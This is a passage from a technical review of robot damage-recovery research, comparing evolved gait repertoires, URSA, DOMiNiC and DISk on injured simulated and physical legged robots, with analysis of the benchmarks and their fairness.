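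The choice of descriptor mattered little on this robot. Cully and colleagues tried ten other descriptors, based on measurements such as energy use or body tilt, and the median speed after 17 trials was never more than 17% below that of the foot-contact version. With descriptors assembled at random from all the measurements, it was only 4% lower on average.

It mattered more in the second experiment, in which an arm with eight joints had to drop a ball into a bin. The researchers broke its joints in 14 ways, by locking one or more at 45 degrees, giving them a permanent offset, or both. The descriptor was the position of the gripper, and the repertoire held about 11,000 arm positions. In 12 of the 14 conditions, every run got the gripper within 5 centimetres of the bin's centre, in a median of fewer than 11 trials. In the other two, only 60% and 80% of runs succeeded. These figures contradict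 the claim on Loria's press page that the arm "always" found a way. The arm can only search the positions in its repertoire, and according to the paper, the ones needed in these two conditions were missing.

A robot can reduce this risk by storing several repertoires. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) describes a version of the algorithm that chooses among several sets of predictions as the trials proceed. In tests that included a damaged physical hexapod, this version did better than random trials. It also did better than a single hand-picked set when that set didn't suit the new situation.

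### Nine trials without a repertoire

Searching without a repertoire failed on the hexapod but can work on other robots. Zhang (2026), in *Nine Trials to Recover*, simulated 75 soft robots built from small blocks, some of which expand and contract. Damage froze 20% of these active blocks. The search adjusted only the timing of the blocks' movements. It started from the robot's old gait, tried three random variations of it, and used a Gaussian process to choose six more. Zhang scored every robot on the worse of two damage patterns, and 69 of the 75 improved on their old gait. The average gain in distance was about five block widths.

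These robots had an easier problem than the hexapod, because most of the body still worked and the old gait was a sensible place to start. The hexapod without a repertoire had to start from random settings of 36 numbers. But a search like Zhang's needs almost no preparation, whereas a repertoire can take weeks of computing. A fair test of a repertoire should therefore compare it with a search that starts from the old gait and gets the same number of trials.

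### URSA learns its repertoire on the robot

URSA, which Grillotti and colleagues introduced in 2025, learns its repertoire on a physical Unitree A1 rather than in a simulator. It extends QDAC, the 2024 method used on the humanoid that kept walking with a disabled knee. In both methods, the skill label describes the behaviour the robot should produce. For example, if the measured feature is foot contact, the label (0.8, 0.3, 0.8, 0.3) means that each left foot should be on the ground 80% of the time and each right foot 30%, which might look like a limp.

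URSA trains its policy to

maximise V(s, z), subject to ‖(1 − γ)ψ(s, z) − z‖ ≤ δ and C(s, z) ≤ 0.

V is the expected task return. The *successor features* ψ are the expected discounted sum of future features, and multiplying by 1 − γ turns this sum into an average. URSA uses γ = 0.995, so a foot that is always on the ground has a sum of 200, which becomes 200 × 0.005 = 1. The first condition therefore keeps the robot's average behaviour within a distance δ of the label. The second condition is a safety constraint, which QDAC lacks. Two adjustable weights make training focus on safety until that condition holds, then on matching the label, and then on the return.

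QDAC needs a person to choose the features. URSA's damage experiments instead use an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress the joint angles and torso height into two numbers, which define the robot's skill space. The repertoire holds 4,096 points in this space, and one policy network receives a point as its label and performs the corresponding skill. When the robot reaches a new safe state, URSA adds that state's point and deletes one of the two points that are closest together, so the points spread out over time. For example, if a one-dimensional repertoire contains 0, 1, 1.2 and 3, and the robot reaches 2, URSA adds 2 and deletes either 1 or 1.2. Unlike MAP-Elites, URSA never removes a point because its skill is slow, so the quality of each skill depends entirely on how well the policy learns to perform it.

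The word "unsupervised" in the paper's title refers to the learned features. URSA also has a task reward. While the robot is upright enough, it earns five times its forward speed, minus smaller penalties for sideways movement and turning. URSA is therefore a reward-plus-diversity method in this report's terms, and its results provide little evidence about DIAYN or METRA.

The safety constraint uses the same measure of uprightness, u. Each step has a cost of 0.7 − u, and the expected discounted sum of these costs must not be positive. A step at u = 0.5 has a cost of 0.2, which a step at u = 0.9, with a cost of −0.2, can offset. The constraint favours skills that keep the robot mostly upright but doesn't rule out every fall.

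Five hours of data were enough to train URSA on the A1 robot. URSA trains mainly on short sequences generated by a learned model of the robot, a technique it takes from an earlier method, DayDreamer. People still had to carry the robot back whenever it left the training area.

### Damage tests on the A1

Grillotti and colleagues compared URSA with DayDreamer, which learns a single way of walking, and DOMiNiC, an extension of DOMiNO for robots whose reward has several parts. In *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality*, Cheng, Vlastelica and colleagues (2023) designed DOMiNiC to make skills as different as possible while keeping each part of the reward above its own minimum, set as a share of an expert's score. For example, a high minimum for reaching a target and a low one for style would let the gait vary as long as the robot arrives. Cheng and colleagues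 tested DOMiNiC on Solo12, a small physical quadruped that had to cross obstacles, but not on damaged robots. The version compared with URSA had eight skills, each performing at least 90% as well as the best policy.

URSA searched its repertoire with Intelligent Trial and Error. Its value network, V, provided the starting predictions for 512 skills, its target number of distinct skills. URSA had eight trials, to match DOMiNiC's eight skills. The damage ranged from one failed joint to the loss of one or two whole legs.

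URSA had the best return in 5 of 9 simulated damage scenarios and in 3 of 5 on the physical robot. In one run with a damaged leg, the A1 recovered within the eight trials. On hardware, URSA did better than DayDreamer in every damage scenario except failure of the back right leg. It also did better with no damage, so learning many skills did not make it slower. But each physical condition had only two runs, and a lucky run could change the order. The simulated results come from five runs each. They also include URSA's return after trying every skill in the repertoire, an upper limit that a real robot couldn't reach.

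In simulation, URSA, the larger of the two skill sets compared earlier, did better after upper-leg damage, while DOMiNiC, the smaller one, did better after whole-leg failures.

### Variety against quality

DOMiNiC's success suggests that quality may matter more than variety once the damage is severe, which is plausible for a four-legged robot such as the A1. A hexapod that loses a leg can still stand on three of the remaining five while it moves the others, but an A1 that loses a leg must balance on two whenever it takes a step, so a clumsy gait may make it fall. URSA also trains every skill in its space, including some that barely move the robot, whereas the robot walked well with all eight of DOMiNiC's skills before the damage.

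This comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the skills, because eight trials let DOMiNiC test all of its skills but let URSA test only 8 of its 512 (1.6%). For the rest, URSA relied on the value network's predictions, which describe the healthy robot and are probably least accurate after the worst injuries.

URSA's skills may also have varied in the wrong ways. Grillotti and colleagues report that some of them share similar gaits and depend on the same limbs, which they attribute partly to having one network perform every skill. The learned features do not prevent this, because two numbers that summarise twelve joints need not distinguish skills that avoid using the back left leg. The researchers add that omitting the rear joints from the autoencoder's input would probably produce less varied rear-leg movement and worse results when a rear leg fails. So even learned features depend on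 someone's guess about which differences will matter. Almost any descriptor worked for the hexapod, but its descriptors had six dimensions, and it had thousands of separately stored controllers and two more legs.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving both methods the same number of skills and trials and varying only how much return each skill may give up. The URSA paper doesn't include such an experiment, and QDAC's results don't separate the explanations either. QDAC's humanoid performed well with a disabled knee, but Grillotti and colleagues found that PPGA, an evolutionary quality-diversity method, did better over the full range of motor failures.

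### A way to measure performance

Intelligent Trial and Error needs only a measure of how well each trial went, not a diagnosis of the damage. *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) instead searches for a new gait without a repertoire, using a fast simulation of the damaged robot that requires a description of what the robot has lost.

Measuring performance can be difficult. The hexapod estimated its distance with a depth camera, and the median estimate was only 2.2% below hand measurements. But when the robot flipped over, the camera software could falsely register a jump of several metres forwards or backwards, so the researchers counted any distance below zero or above two metres as zero. A person also has to set the rule for when the robot starts searching, such as after a certain drop in speed.

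A single trial may also give a misleading result. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) studies robots that start each trial from wherever the last one left them. Its method predicts how a gait will behave over repeated runs, and the experiments use a separate run to test the gait finally chosen.

None of the experiments in this section searched a repertoire learned without a task reward. Such a search would need a task score for every skill on the healthy robot before it could make its first predictions. It would also need a measure of how similar the skills are. DIAYN's labels do not provide one, because label 3 is no more similar to label 4 than to label 40. The search therefore could not use a failed trial of one skill to predict how the others would perform unless someone had first run each skill and recorded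 a descriptor of its behaviour.

### Trials that do no further harm

Searching only for speed can break the robot. Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors*, using a simulated iCub, a humanoid that costs about €250,000. The robot had to learn to crawl with locked arm or leg joints, and a trial counted as unsafe if its total contact force with the ground exceeded a limit. With the original algorithm, a median of about 29 out of 30 trials were unsafe, as were most of the gaits it finally chose.

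Their version stores the simulated contact force with each behaviour and models it with a second Gaussian process. It then chooses the trial with the highest

expected improvement × probability of being safe.

A gait with an expected improvement of 0.10 and a 20% chance of being safe scores 0.020. A gait with an expected improvement of 0.04 and a 90% chance of being safe scores 0.036, so the robot tries it first. Unsafe trials fell sharply, to below 10 for three of the four kinds of damage and to 14 for the fourth. The safe gaits the robot found were also faster, but even a few unsafe trials may be too many for a fragile robot. The first safety predictions come from a simulation of the undamaged robot, and Papaspyros and colleagues note that a fast gait for that body can be harmful on a damaged one. URSA's safety constraint has the same weakness, because the robot learns it before being damaged.

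Choosing a gait for safety also reduces the performance gain. In a separate analysis, Zhang accepted a new gait only if it strained the soft robot's body no more than the old gait did after the damage. This rule kept 48.7% of the average gain. It applied only to the choice of the final gait, so the nine trials could still exceed that limit.

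## How do these skills compare with evolved repertoires when a leg weakens?

The hexapod, SMERL's half-cheetah and URSA's A1 differed in body, damage and number of trials, so their results can't show whether evolution or reinforcement learning better prepares a robot for a weak leg. In 2022, Chalumeau and colleagues tested eight methods of both kinds on the same simulated robots. After severe changes, an evolutionary method usually did best. But the evolved repertoires had up to 1,024 gaits to choose from, while the other methods almost certainly had five. All eight methods use a task reward. DIAYN and DADS without a task reward appear only in an appendix, where they did far worse.

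### Eight methods, two hours each

Four of the methods train skills with soft actor-critic and a mutual-information bonus. Two are versions of SMERL, one with DIAYN's bonus and one with DADS's, and they add the bonus only when a skill's return is within 10% of a target. The other two, DIAYN+Reward and DADS+Reward, always add the bonus to the task reward. Each of the four learned five skills.

The other four are quality-diversity methods. MAP-Elites fills its repertoire by making random changes to stored controllers. The hexapod's controller had only 36 numbers, but each controller here is a neural network with 65,536 weights in one layer alone. Random changes to that many weights rarely improve a gait. PGA-MAP-Elites ("policy gradient assisted") therefore makes random changes to only half of the controllers it copies. It improves the rest using a critic, which estimates how much reward each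 action will lead to and is trained on the pooled experience of all the gaits tried.

MAP-Elites and PGA-MAP-Elites need a behaviour descriptor. For the walking tasks, Chalumeau and colleagues used the share of time each foot touches the ground, as on the hexapod. AURORA instead learns its descriptor with an autoencoder that compresses each controller's trajectory into five numbers. The program recalculates every stored descriptor whenever it retrains the autoencoder. PGA-AURORA, introduced in this study, adds PGA-MAP-Elites' gradient updates to AURORA.

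Every method trained for two hours on one graphics card, with five seeds per task. The damage tests used the ant, the two-legged walker and the half-cheetah, all of which had to run forwards without wasting energy. The evolutionary methods run thousands of simulations in parallel, so they got far more practice in the same time. The DIAYN-based methods took about 10 million simulator steps on average, PGA-MAP-Elites 180 million and MAP-Elites 1.6 billion.

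Chalumeau and colleagues argue that only time matters when a good simulator is available. That is reasonable for a repertoire prepared before the robot is deployed, but it would not hold for learning on a physical robot. The D'Kitty robots took 300,000 steps in 20 hours. At that pace, 10 million steps would take four weeks, 180 million about 16 months, and 1.6 billion about 12 years.

### Fast gaits and varied gaits

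The table shows the score of the best gait each method found for the healthy robots, as a median over five seeds. The last column gives the *QD score*, which measures the variety of the ant's gaits as well as their speed. The gaits are sorted into 1,024 cells by foot contact, and the QD score is the sum of the best score in each filled cell, with a constant added to each score so that filling a cell always raises the total.

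| Method | Ant, best gait | Walker, best gait | Half-cheetah, best gait | Ant, QD score (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMERL with DIAYN | 1,710 | 1,190 | 1,890 | 62 |
| SMERL with DADS | 1,610 | 1,170 | 1,920 | 83 |
| DIAYN+Reward | 1,340 | 1,000 | 2,130 | 129 |
| DADS+Reward | 1,240 | 630 | 1,890 | 288 |
| PGA-MAP-Elites | 1,450 | 1,220 | 1,750 | 919 |
| PGA-AURORA | 1,440 | 1,050 | 1,470 | 733 |
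| MAP-Elites | 425 | 687 | 1,230 | 908 |
| AURORA | 505 | 571 | 1,210 | 582 |
| DIAYN, no task reward | 219 | 342 | 463 | 75 |
| DADS, no task reward | 218 | 350 | 404 | 113 |

A high QD score doesn't imply a fast gait. MAP-Elites and PGA-MAP-Elites have nearly the same QD score on the ant, but MAP-Elites' best gait scores less than a third as high as PGA-MAP-Elites'. SMERL with DIAYN has the best gait for the ant but the lowest QD score, even lower than DIAYN's without a task reward. This is unsurprising given SMERL's switch.

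The measure also favours the evolutionary methods, because it uses the same descriptor that guides MAP-Elites and PGA-MAP-Elites. Chalumeau and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They gave the mutual-information methods more than five entries by saving all five skills every 100,000 training steps and sorting these snapshots into the cells too. If those are simulator steps, a run of 10 million steps would yield about 500 snapshots, fewer than half the number of cells.

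The mutual-information methods filled a good part of the foot-contact grid but not its edges, which hold lopsided gaits and gaits that use only one foot. This difference from evolved repertoires matters for a damaged leg because Chalumeau and colleagues expect such gaits to cope better with changes to the body.

### From a dead leg to an overpowered one

The researchers damaged each robot by multiplying the strength of every motor in one leg by the same factor. They changed two of the ant's eight motors, the three in the walker's left leg and the three in the half-cheetah's front leg. They tested 20 factors from 0, a dead leg, to 4.5, a leg that swings much faster than it did in training. The paper doesn't say how the factors were spaced, but if they were evenly spaced, only five of the 20 weakened the leg. In a separate test, the researchers varied gravity, starting from a quarter of its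 normal strength.

For changes of less than 50%, PGA-MAP-Elites and PGA-AURORA did about as well as the mutual-information methods, while MAP-Elites and AURORA did worse on every robot. Evolutionary methods had the advantage under larger changes. A quality-diversity method was best in 10 of the 12 extreme cases, which were the two ends of each range for two kinds of change on three robots.

That count includes gravity cases as well as leg damage. Six of the 12 cases involve a leg, and only three of those involve a dead one. If both exceptions were leg cases, evolution would have been best in four of the six, and if both involved a dead leg, it would have been best in only one of the three. So the count alone is fairly weak evidence about dead legs.

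The best-known percentages come only from the gravity test. With gravity at a quarter of normal, PGA-MAP-Elites lost at most 40% of its score, and the mutual-information methods lost at least 60%. MAP-Elites looks even more robust on the ant, where it never lost more than 20% at any gravity, while most methods lost at least 70% at both extremes. However, a method that starts with a low score can lose a small share of it and still score lowest. MAP-Elites started at 425, so a 20% loss would leave it at 340, and SMERL with DIAYN would have to lose 80% of its 1,710 to fall that low.

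On the ant, SMERL with DIAYN, which uses the switch, scored over 20% more than DIAYN+Reward when the leg's strength changed by less than a quarter. DIAYN+Reward did better once the leg fell below about 40% of its normal strength, and the two were level when the leg was far too strong. Kumar and colleagues had found something similar on the walker, where a plain sum of rewards coped better with motor failure than the switch did. Because the pattern appears on two different robots, it is more likely that a 10% margin is too strict for severe leg damage.

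### Five candidates against a thousand

After each change, Chalumeau and colleagues ran each of a method's learned skills 100 times and kept the one with the best median score. They don't state how many candidates each method had, but the mutual-information methods almost certainly had five. They define such a method's collection as the policies obtained from all values of the label, and there were five values. They describe the saved snapshots only as a way to measure diversity. In their conclusion, they also suggest giving these methods a repertoire in future to enlarge the "pool of available options".

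A full repertoire of 1,024 gaits would therefore get 102,400 trials, and five skills would get 500. At 8 seconds a trial, as on the hexapod, testing the repertoire would take nine and a half days and testing the five skills would take 67 minutes. Even with one trial each, the repertoire would take over two hours and the five skills 40 seconds. The benchmark shows whether a collection contains a gait that still works, but not whether a damaged robot could find it in time. Intelligent Trial and Error could shorten the search, but the study didn't include it.

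An example with invented numbers shows how much the number of available behaviours could matter. Suppose each of five skills has a 20% chance of still working after the damage. If the chances are independent, at least one skill works 67% of the time. If each of 1,024 gaits has only a 1% chance, also independent, at least one works more than 99.99% of the time. Real gaits in a repertoire resemble their neighbours, so their chances are not independent and the repertoire's true advantage would be smaller.

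There is some direct evidence that repertoire size matters. In *Evolving Gaits for Damage Control in a Hexapod Robot*, Mailer, Nitschke and Raw (2021) ran Intelligent Trial and Error with two repertoire sizes on a hexapod with several kinds of leg failure, and concluded that size was critical to how well the robot adapted. They compared evolved repertoires with each other, though, so their result doesn't show how much of the gap in the 2022 benchmark comes from size.

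Repertoire size can't be the whole explanation, because MAP-Elites and AURORA also had large repertoires and did worse than the five-skill methods when the change was small. A large collection of slow gaits is little use when the damage is mild enough that a fast gait still works. The limit of five also partly reflects a weakness of the mutual-information methods, which often struggle to learn many distinct skills, according to Chalumeau and colleagues. However, DIAYN's original experiments often used 50 labels, so it could handle more than five.

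A fairer test would have taken little extra work, because the researchers had already saved the snapshots. They could have let the mutual-information methods choose among them too, or limited every method to the same number of trials. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* gives every method of choosing a gait the same candidates and the same number of trials.

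### Does foot contact explain the advantage?

As on the hexapod, sorting gaits by foot contact preserves some that hardly use a given leg. This gave MAP-Elites and PGA-MAP-Elites an advantage over the mutual-information methods. On tasks where the descriptor was the robot's position, Chalumeau and colleagues made the comparison fairer by limiting the discriminator to position too. They considered this impossible for foot contact, because it is measured as the fraction of the whole episode each foot spends on the ground, while the discriminator receives one state at a time. Giving the discriminator the momentary contact of each foot might have partly solved this.

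In a task where the ant could move in any direction, removing the position hint cut DADS+Reward's coverage of the floor by about three quarters and DIAYN+Reward's by 40%.

AURORA and PGA-AURORA provide the best test of whether the evolutionary methods needed information about foot contact, because neither was given it. AURORA adapted almost as well as MAP-Elites. On the ant, PGA-AURORA adapted better than PGA-MAP-Elites at every gravity and over 80% of the range of leg strengths. This information was therefore not essential to the evolutionary methods' success on the ant, which agrees with the hexapod experiments, where almost any descriptor worked.

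The comparison with the mutual-information methods is less clear. Chalumeau and colleagues write that PGA-AURORA, which had the same prior knowledge as those methods, lost about the same share of its score. Yet they also list it among the methods that adapt better to extreme changes. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the first describes the whole range of changes and the second only its ends. Either way, the case for evolution is weaker without the hand-chosen descriptor. PGA-AURORA also kept its advantage in practice and probably in the number of candidates, so even this comparison isn't equal.

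### Settings and hurdles

Evolution may be easier to set up. The researchers ran DADS+Reward with nine combinations of diversity weight and entropy weight, and MAP-Elites with nine combinations of two settings that control the size of its random changes, using five seeds for each combination. MAP-Elites had the higher median QD score on all four tasks, and on the forward-running ant its worst combination beat DADS+Reward's best. On that task, though, MAP-Elites' scores also varied more than DADS+Reward's. The experiment covered only two of the eight methods and measured only QD scores, not how the settings affect performance after damage.

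A hurdle test on the half-cheetah showed that a large, varied repertoire isn't always useful. A controller trained for 200 million steps to pick a skill every ten steps, as in the original DIAYN experiment. It learned to clear several hurdles in a row with skills from PGA-MAP-Elites or DIAYN+Reward, and did about equally well with either. It failed with skills from every other method, including MAP-Elites, which had the highest QD score on the half-cheetah. The robot was undamaged in this test, but the result suggests that the QD score may be a poor predictor of which skills will help in a new situation.

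In a maze where the ant was supposed to walk around the walls to a target, all four mutual-information methods found a way to jump over a wall. They reached higher scores than the evolutionary methods while exploring less of the maze. Reinforcement learning without a diversity bonus didn't find the jump. When the researchers moved the target after training, PGA-MAP-Elites and PGA-AURORA did as well as DIAYN+Reward and DADS+Reward.

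### DIAYN and DADS without the task reward

The appendix reports the same leg and gravity tests on purely unsupervised versions of DIAYN and DADS, which performed much worse than the versions with a task reward. Chalumeau and colleagues conclude that the two methods neither learn good gaits consistently nor adapt when the dynamics change.

Most of that failure was there before the damage. DIAYN's best gait scored only 13% as much as the best gait from SMERL with DIAYN on the healthy ant, 29% as much on the healthy walker and 24% as much on the healthy half-cheetah. These are the best results from all the snapshots saved during training, so DIAYN did poorly even with a larger pool to choose from. Kumar and colleagues' test of DIAYN had the same limitation, so neither study shows that damage harms reward-free skills more than other skills.

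The DADS result is also weaker evidence because, unlike in the original method, the prediction network receives only the label. It has to predict how every joint will move without information about where the robot is in its stride. It can output a mixture of four predictions, which helps a little. The original DADS might well have learned better gaits, especially since its best ant skills used continuous labels and a network that predicted only position.

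### Later comparisons

The closest thing to a later replication is the evaluation of QDAC, the method whose humanoid kept walking with a disabled knee. In 2024, Grillotti and colleagues compared QDAC with SMERL, DOMiNO and three evolutionary methods, using ten seeds. The strongest evolutionary method, PPGA, again combines evolution with policy gradients.

| Change after training | Result |
|---|---|
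| Humanoid, weak or dead left knee | PPGA better than QDAC |
| Ant, gravity from half to three times normal | PPGA and DOMiNO slightly better than the best version of QDAC |
| Walker, altered friction | PPGA and DCG-ME, another evolutionary method, marginally better than QDAC |
| Humanoid, hurdles | QDAC's model-based version clearly best |

This supports the 2022 finding that evolution with gradients works well under changed dynamics, but the advantage is smaller and less general. DOMiNO, which uses reinforcement learning alone, did about as well as PPGA when gravity changed. The damage is also milder, affecting one of the humanoid's 17 motors rather than a whole leg.

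These tests share the earlier benchmark's main problem, which is that a large repertoire gets more trials than a small set, because Grillotti and colleagues evaluated every skill of every method and kept the best. They also used foot contact as the descriptor for the knee test, while SMERL had to rely on DIAYN's discriminator. *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity* (2024) reuses the knee, hurdle and friction tests and also tries every skill.

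In the URSA experiments, which did limit the trials, DOMiNiC's smaller set of skills did better after whole-leg failures in simulation. These experiments used different methods and a different robot, so they don't overturn the 2022 result, but they suggest that a large repertoire loses some of its advantage when the robot has to find the right gait quickly.

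## What happens when the body breaks while skills are still being learned?

In most of the damage experiments above, the robot finished learning before anything broke. A robot may instead lose a motor while it is still learning, and the skills it learns next will suit the damaged body. It should keep its earlier skills in case someone repairs the motor or a different one fails. Shafiullah and Pinto studied this problem in *One After Another* with DISk (Discovery of Incremental Skills), an unsupervised method that learns one skill at a time.

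### One network for every skill

DIAYN and DADS train all their skills together in a single network. Sharing the network is efficient on a fixed body, because what it learns about balance for one skill helps with the others. But sharing does harm when the dynamics change during training. If one of the ant's legs stops working after a million steps, every later episode comes from the damaged ant, whichever skill is being trained. Each update changes weights that all the skills use, and there are no new episodes to test how those skills would then work on the intact ant. DIAYN's discriminator and DADS's prediction network also have to adjust, so the reward changes while the policy is still adapting to the damage.

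Losing earlier abilities through later learning is called *catastrophic forgetting*. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, state what an agent must achieve to avoid it. For every earlier condition κ,

V_κ(π) ≥ V_κ(π_κ) − ε,

where π is the current policy, π_κ is the best policy the agent had found under condition κ, V_κ is the expected discounted reward under that condition, and ε is the loss one is willing to tolerate. For example, suppose an ant scores 900 with its left front leg dead and then trains with another leg dead. If it scores only 500 when the left front leg fails again, and ε is 90, it has forgotten.

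### An objective for one skill at a time

DISk starts from DIAYN's objective. With M equally likely skills, the objective is an average with one term per skill:

F = (1/M) Σₘ [H(S) − H(S | zₘ) + H(A | S, zₘ)].

H(S) is the entropy of the states that all the skills visit between them, and H(S | zₘ) is the entropy of the states that skill m visits. Now suppose that the first M − 1 skills are finished and will not change. DISk keeps only the term for the new skill:

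F_M = H(S) − H(S | z_M) + H(A | S, z_M).

The new skill should therefore add variety to the collection, behave consistently and act as randomly as those two aims allow. The derivation is slightly loose, because H(S) also appears in the terms for the earlier skills, and the new skill affects it there too. The full objective would therefore give H(S) M times the weight. This probably matters little in practice, because the program rescales the two state terms to similar sizes.

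Every skill has its own policy network, and its weights stay fixed once its training ends. Soft actor-critic takes care of the action entropy, as in DIAYN. DISk estimates the other two terms from distances between states, since widely spread states have high entropy and tightly packed ones have low entropy. The reward at each step is

r = β · d_old − α · d_own.

Here d_old is the distance from the new state to its third-nearest neighbour among 256 states sampled from earlier skills, and d_own is the same distance measured among the last 50 states of the skill in training. For the ant, both distances use only the robot's velocity across the floor. The program sets β and α to the inverses of the average distances it recorded for the previous skill.

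Suppose d_old averaged 1 metre per second and d_own averaged 0.2, so β is 1 and α is 5. Suppose also that the only earlier skill runs east at 1 metre per second.

| New behaviour | d_old | d_own | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run east at 1 m/s | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| Run north at 1 m/s | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Run north at 2 m/s | 2.2 | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Lurch about unpredictably | 1.0 | 0.4 | −1.0 |

DISk's reward keeps rising as a skill runs north faster, unlike DIAYN's, which has a ceiling that lets skills stay almost still. DISk's first skill has no earlier skills to differ from, so it earns 1 − α · d_own at each step for surviving and being consistent. On the healthy ant, this skill learned to stand still. The second skill flipped the ant over, which ended the episode, and later skills learned to travel.

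A new skill is trained partly on the steps stored from earlier skills, with the reward recalculated for the new skill. Shafiullah and Pinto tested this by adding four skills to an ant that already had six, training each new skill for 250,000 steps. The new skills were much more varied when they could use the old data.

Before training each skill, DISk reruns all the earlier ones in the current environment. This should help after damage. If the eastward skill depended on a leg that has stopped working, it no longer moves the agent east, so a new skill that does run east counts as different. DISk can therefore learn to run east again with the damaged body.

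### A different dead leg every million steps

In the main damage experiment, the motors in one of the ant's four legs did not respond to commands. The disabled leg changed every million steps over 10 million steps of training. DISk learned 20 skills at an average of 500,000 steps each, or about two skills between changes. The experiment compared DISk with Off-DADS, the version of DADS with a replay buffer that had been used to train the D'Kitty robots. Off-DADS was trained through the same changes.

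Both methods learned some skills that moved the damaged ant across the floor, but Off-DADS did best when the broken leg was the latest to break. Shafiullah and Pinto also compared two snapshots of the same Off-DADS agent, one from 300,000 steps after the broken leg last changed and one from the end of training, 700,000 steps later. The later snapshot did worse whichever of the other three legs was broken. This is the paper's best evidence of forgetting, because it rules out the agent never having learned to use those bodies. But it consists of plotted paths, without average distances or a comparison over several runs.

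Each DISk skill kept working with the dead leg it had trained on. The design all but guarantees this, since the same network on the same body produces the same behaviour. The more informative result is that a new network can learn to travel on a three-legged ant in about 500,000 steps without a task reward.

For the ant with a broken leg, the figures and appendix include results for DISk and Off-DADS but not for DIAYN. DIAYN's shared network is a good reason to expect it to forget skills too.

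The experiment also provides little evidence about new damage, because every leg that was dead in the tests had already been dead in two or three of the ten training phases. The results show whether a robot remembers how to cope with a familiar injury, which is useful if injuries recur, but not how it would cope with two dead legs or a locked joint. A real robot would also have to find the right skill. With 20 skills, few-shot selection would take 20 trials, and most of those skills would have been trained with a different leg dead.

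It is also unclear whether these skills would work after a repair. The ant always had one dead leg during this training, so the torques a skill sent to that leg had no effect, and the entropy bonus favoured random ones. Once the leg worked again, those torques would move it and could trip the ant.

### The vanishing blocks

In another experiment, the ant's body stayed intact but its surroundings changed. A ring of 40 immovable blocks enclosed the ant, and the program removed them in order around the circle over 5 million steps of training. It removed one block every 125,000 steps in the "fast" version, two every 250,000 in the "even" version, and ten every 1.25 million in the "slow" version.

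Off-DADS learned to leave through the first gap and made little use of the ones that opened later. DISk's later skills started with new networks when more of the ring was open, and they went in the new directions. The researchers measured variety by the *Hausdorff distance* between the places where one skill ends and the places where all the others end. This distance is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. DISk scored higher than DIAYN and Off-DADS at all three speeds.

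DISk struggled most with the fast version, because the environment kept changing while a single skill was training. An injury partway through a skill's training could cause the same problem. The broken-leg schedule may have avoided this problem, since exactly two skills, at 500,000 steps each, fit between changes of the broken leg.

Shafiullah and Pinto then removed all the blocks and trained a controller to reach goals up to 15 units away along each axis, choosing a skill every ten steps. The controller generally converged within 100,000 to 200,000 steps with DISk's skills, took about 500,000 with Off-DADS's, and never converged with DIAYN's. DISk and Off-DADS gave similar results, however, when the skills had been learned in the fast version. These results come from three runs and show that skills learned in changing surroundings can be useful later, but the researchers did not test the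 skills from the broken ant this way.

### Intact bodies and DIAYN's failure on the ant

When the robots' bodies and surroundings stayed the same, DISk's skills ended farther apart than those of DIAYN and Off-DADS on the ant, the hopper and the swimmer (a chain of segments that moves through fluid). DISk did worse than both on the half-cheetah. Shafiullah and Pinto attribute this to DISk's separate networks, arguing that sharing a network speeds up learning on an easy robot such as the half-cheetah, while learning skills one by one gives better results on hard ones. That is plausible, but the paper has no independent measure of difficulty, and the half-cheetah has twice as many motors as the hopper.

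DIAYN did poorly on the ant. The researchers' explanation is that it stopped learning once its discriminator became perfect. They had given every method the robot's velocity, which makes it easy to tell apart ten skills that each move the ant slowly in a different direction. DIAYN's reward can therefore reach its maximum before the ant has gone far.

The ceiling is probably only part of the explanation. When Shafiullah and Pinto gave every DIAYN skill its own network, the skills became more varied, even though the ceiling was the same. They suggest that separate networks are harder to coordinate around small differences that satisfy the discriminator. If so, some of DISk's advantage on the intact ant comes from using separate networks rather than from learning skills in sequence.

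Training the skills one after another also matters. When the researchers used DISk's reward to train ten separate networks in parallel, none of them learned anything useful. Each skill was rewarded for differing from nine others that were also changing, which probably left it without a stable target.

They also tried adding DIAYN's labels gradually. This version again used one network per skill. It started with two labels and added more whenever the discriminator's average probability for the correct label reached about 0.85. In the vanishing-blocks environment, it learned one or two skills that used newly opened space, whereas ordinary DIAYN learned none. Its other skills were degenerate, so adding labels over time is a poor substitute for DISk's reward.

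### Later work on changing conditions

Other researchers have also trained skills in turn. *Unsupervised Skill Discovery via Recurrent Skill Training* (2022) trains the skills in repeated cycles, with a reward for covering new states, and reports more coverage and variety than methods that train skills in parallel. In *Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Learning Shared Structures across Changing Environments*, Lee and Seo (2023) reward each new skill for reaching states that the agent cannot already reach by combining earlier ones, and they check for redundant skills. Their method learned useful skills across changing mazes and locomotion environments. This supports the incremental approach, though a change in the environment does not necessarily involve a change in the agent's body.

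Recent studies of robots that break during learning mostly use a task reward. Coursey and colleagues removed a whole limb from the half-cheetah or the ant and later restored it, changing the body every million steps. The half-cheetah's sequence was healthy, no back leg, healthy, no front leg, no back leg, healthy, no front leg, healthy. Unlike the broken-ant experiment, this tests whether the agent remembers how to use its healthy body. The agent also had to stay below a speed limit, and it knew when each change occurred. Agents trained with existing methods generally failed to both remember earlier conditions and stay below the limit.

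One of the techniques in that study, elastic weight consolidation, keeps a single network but penalises changes to weights that were important in earlier conditions. It needs less storage than DISk's growing set of networks, but it only partly protects those weights, whereas a frozen network can't change at all. Versions adapted for safety reduced but did not remove the conflict between memory and the speed limit.

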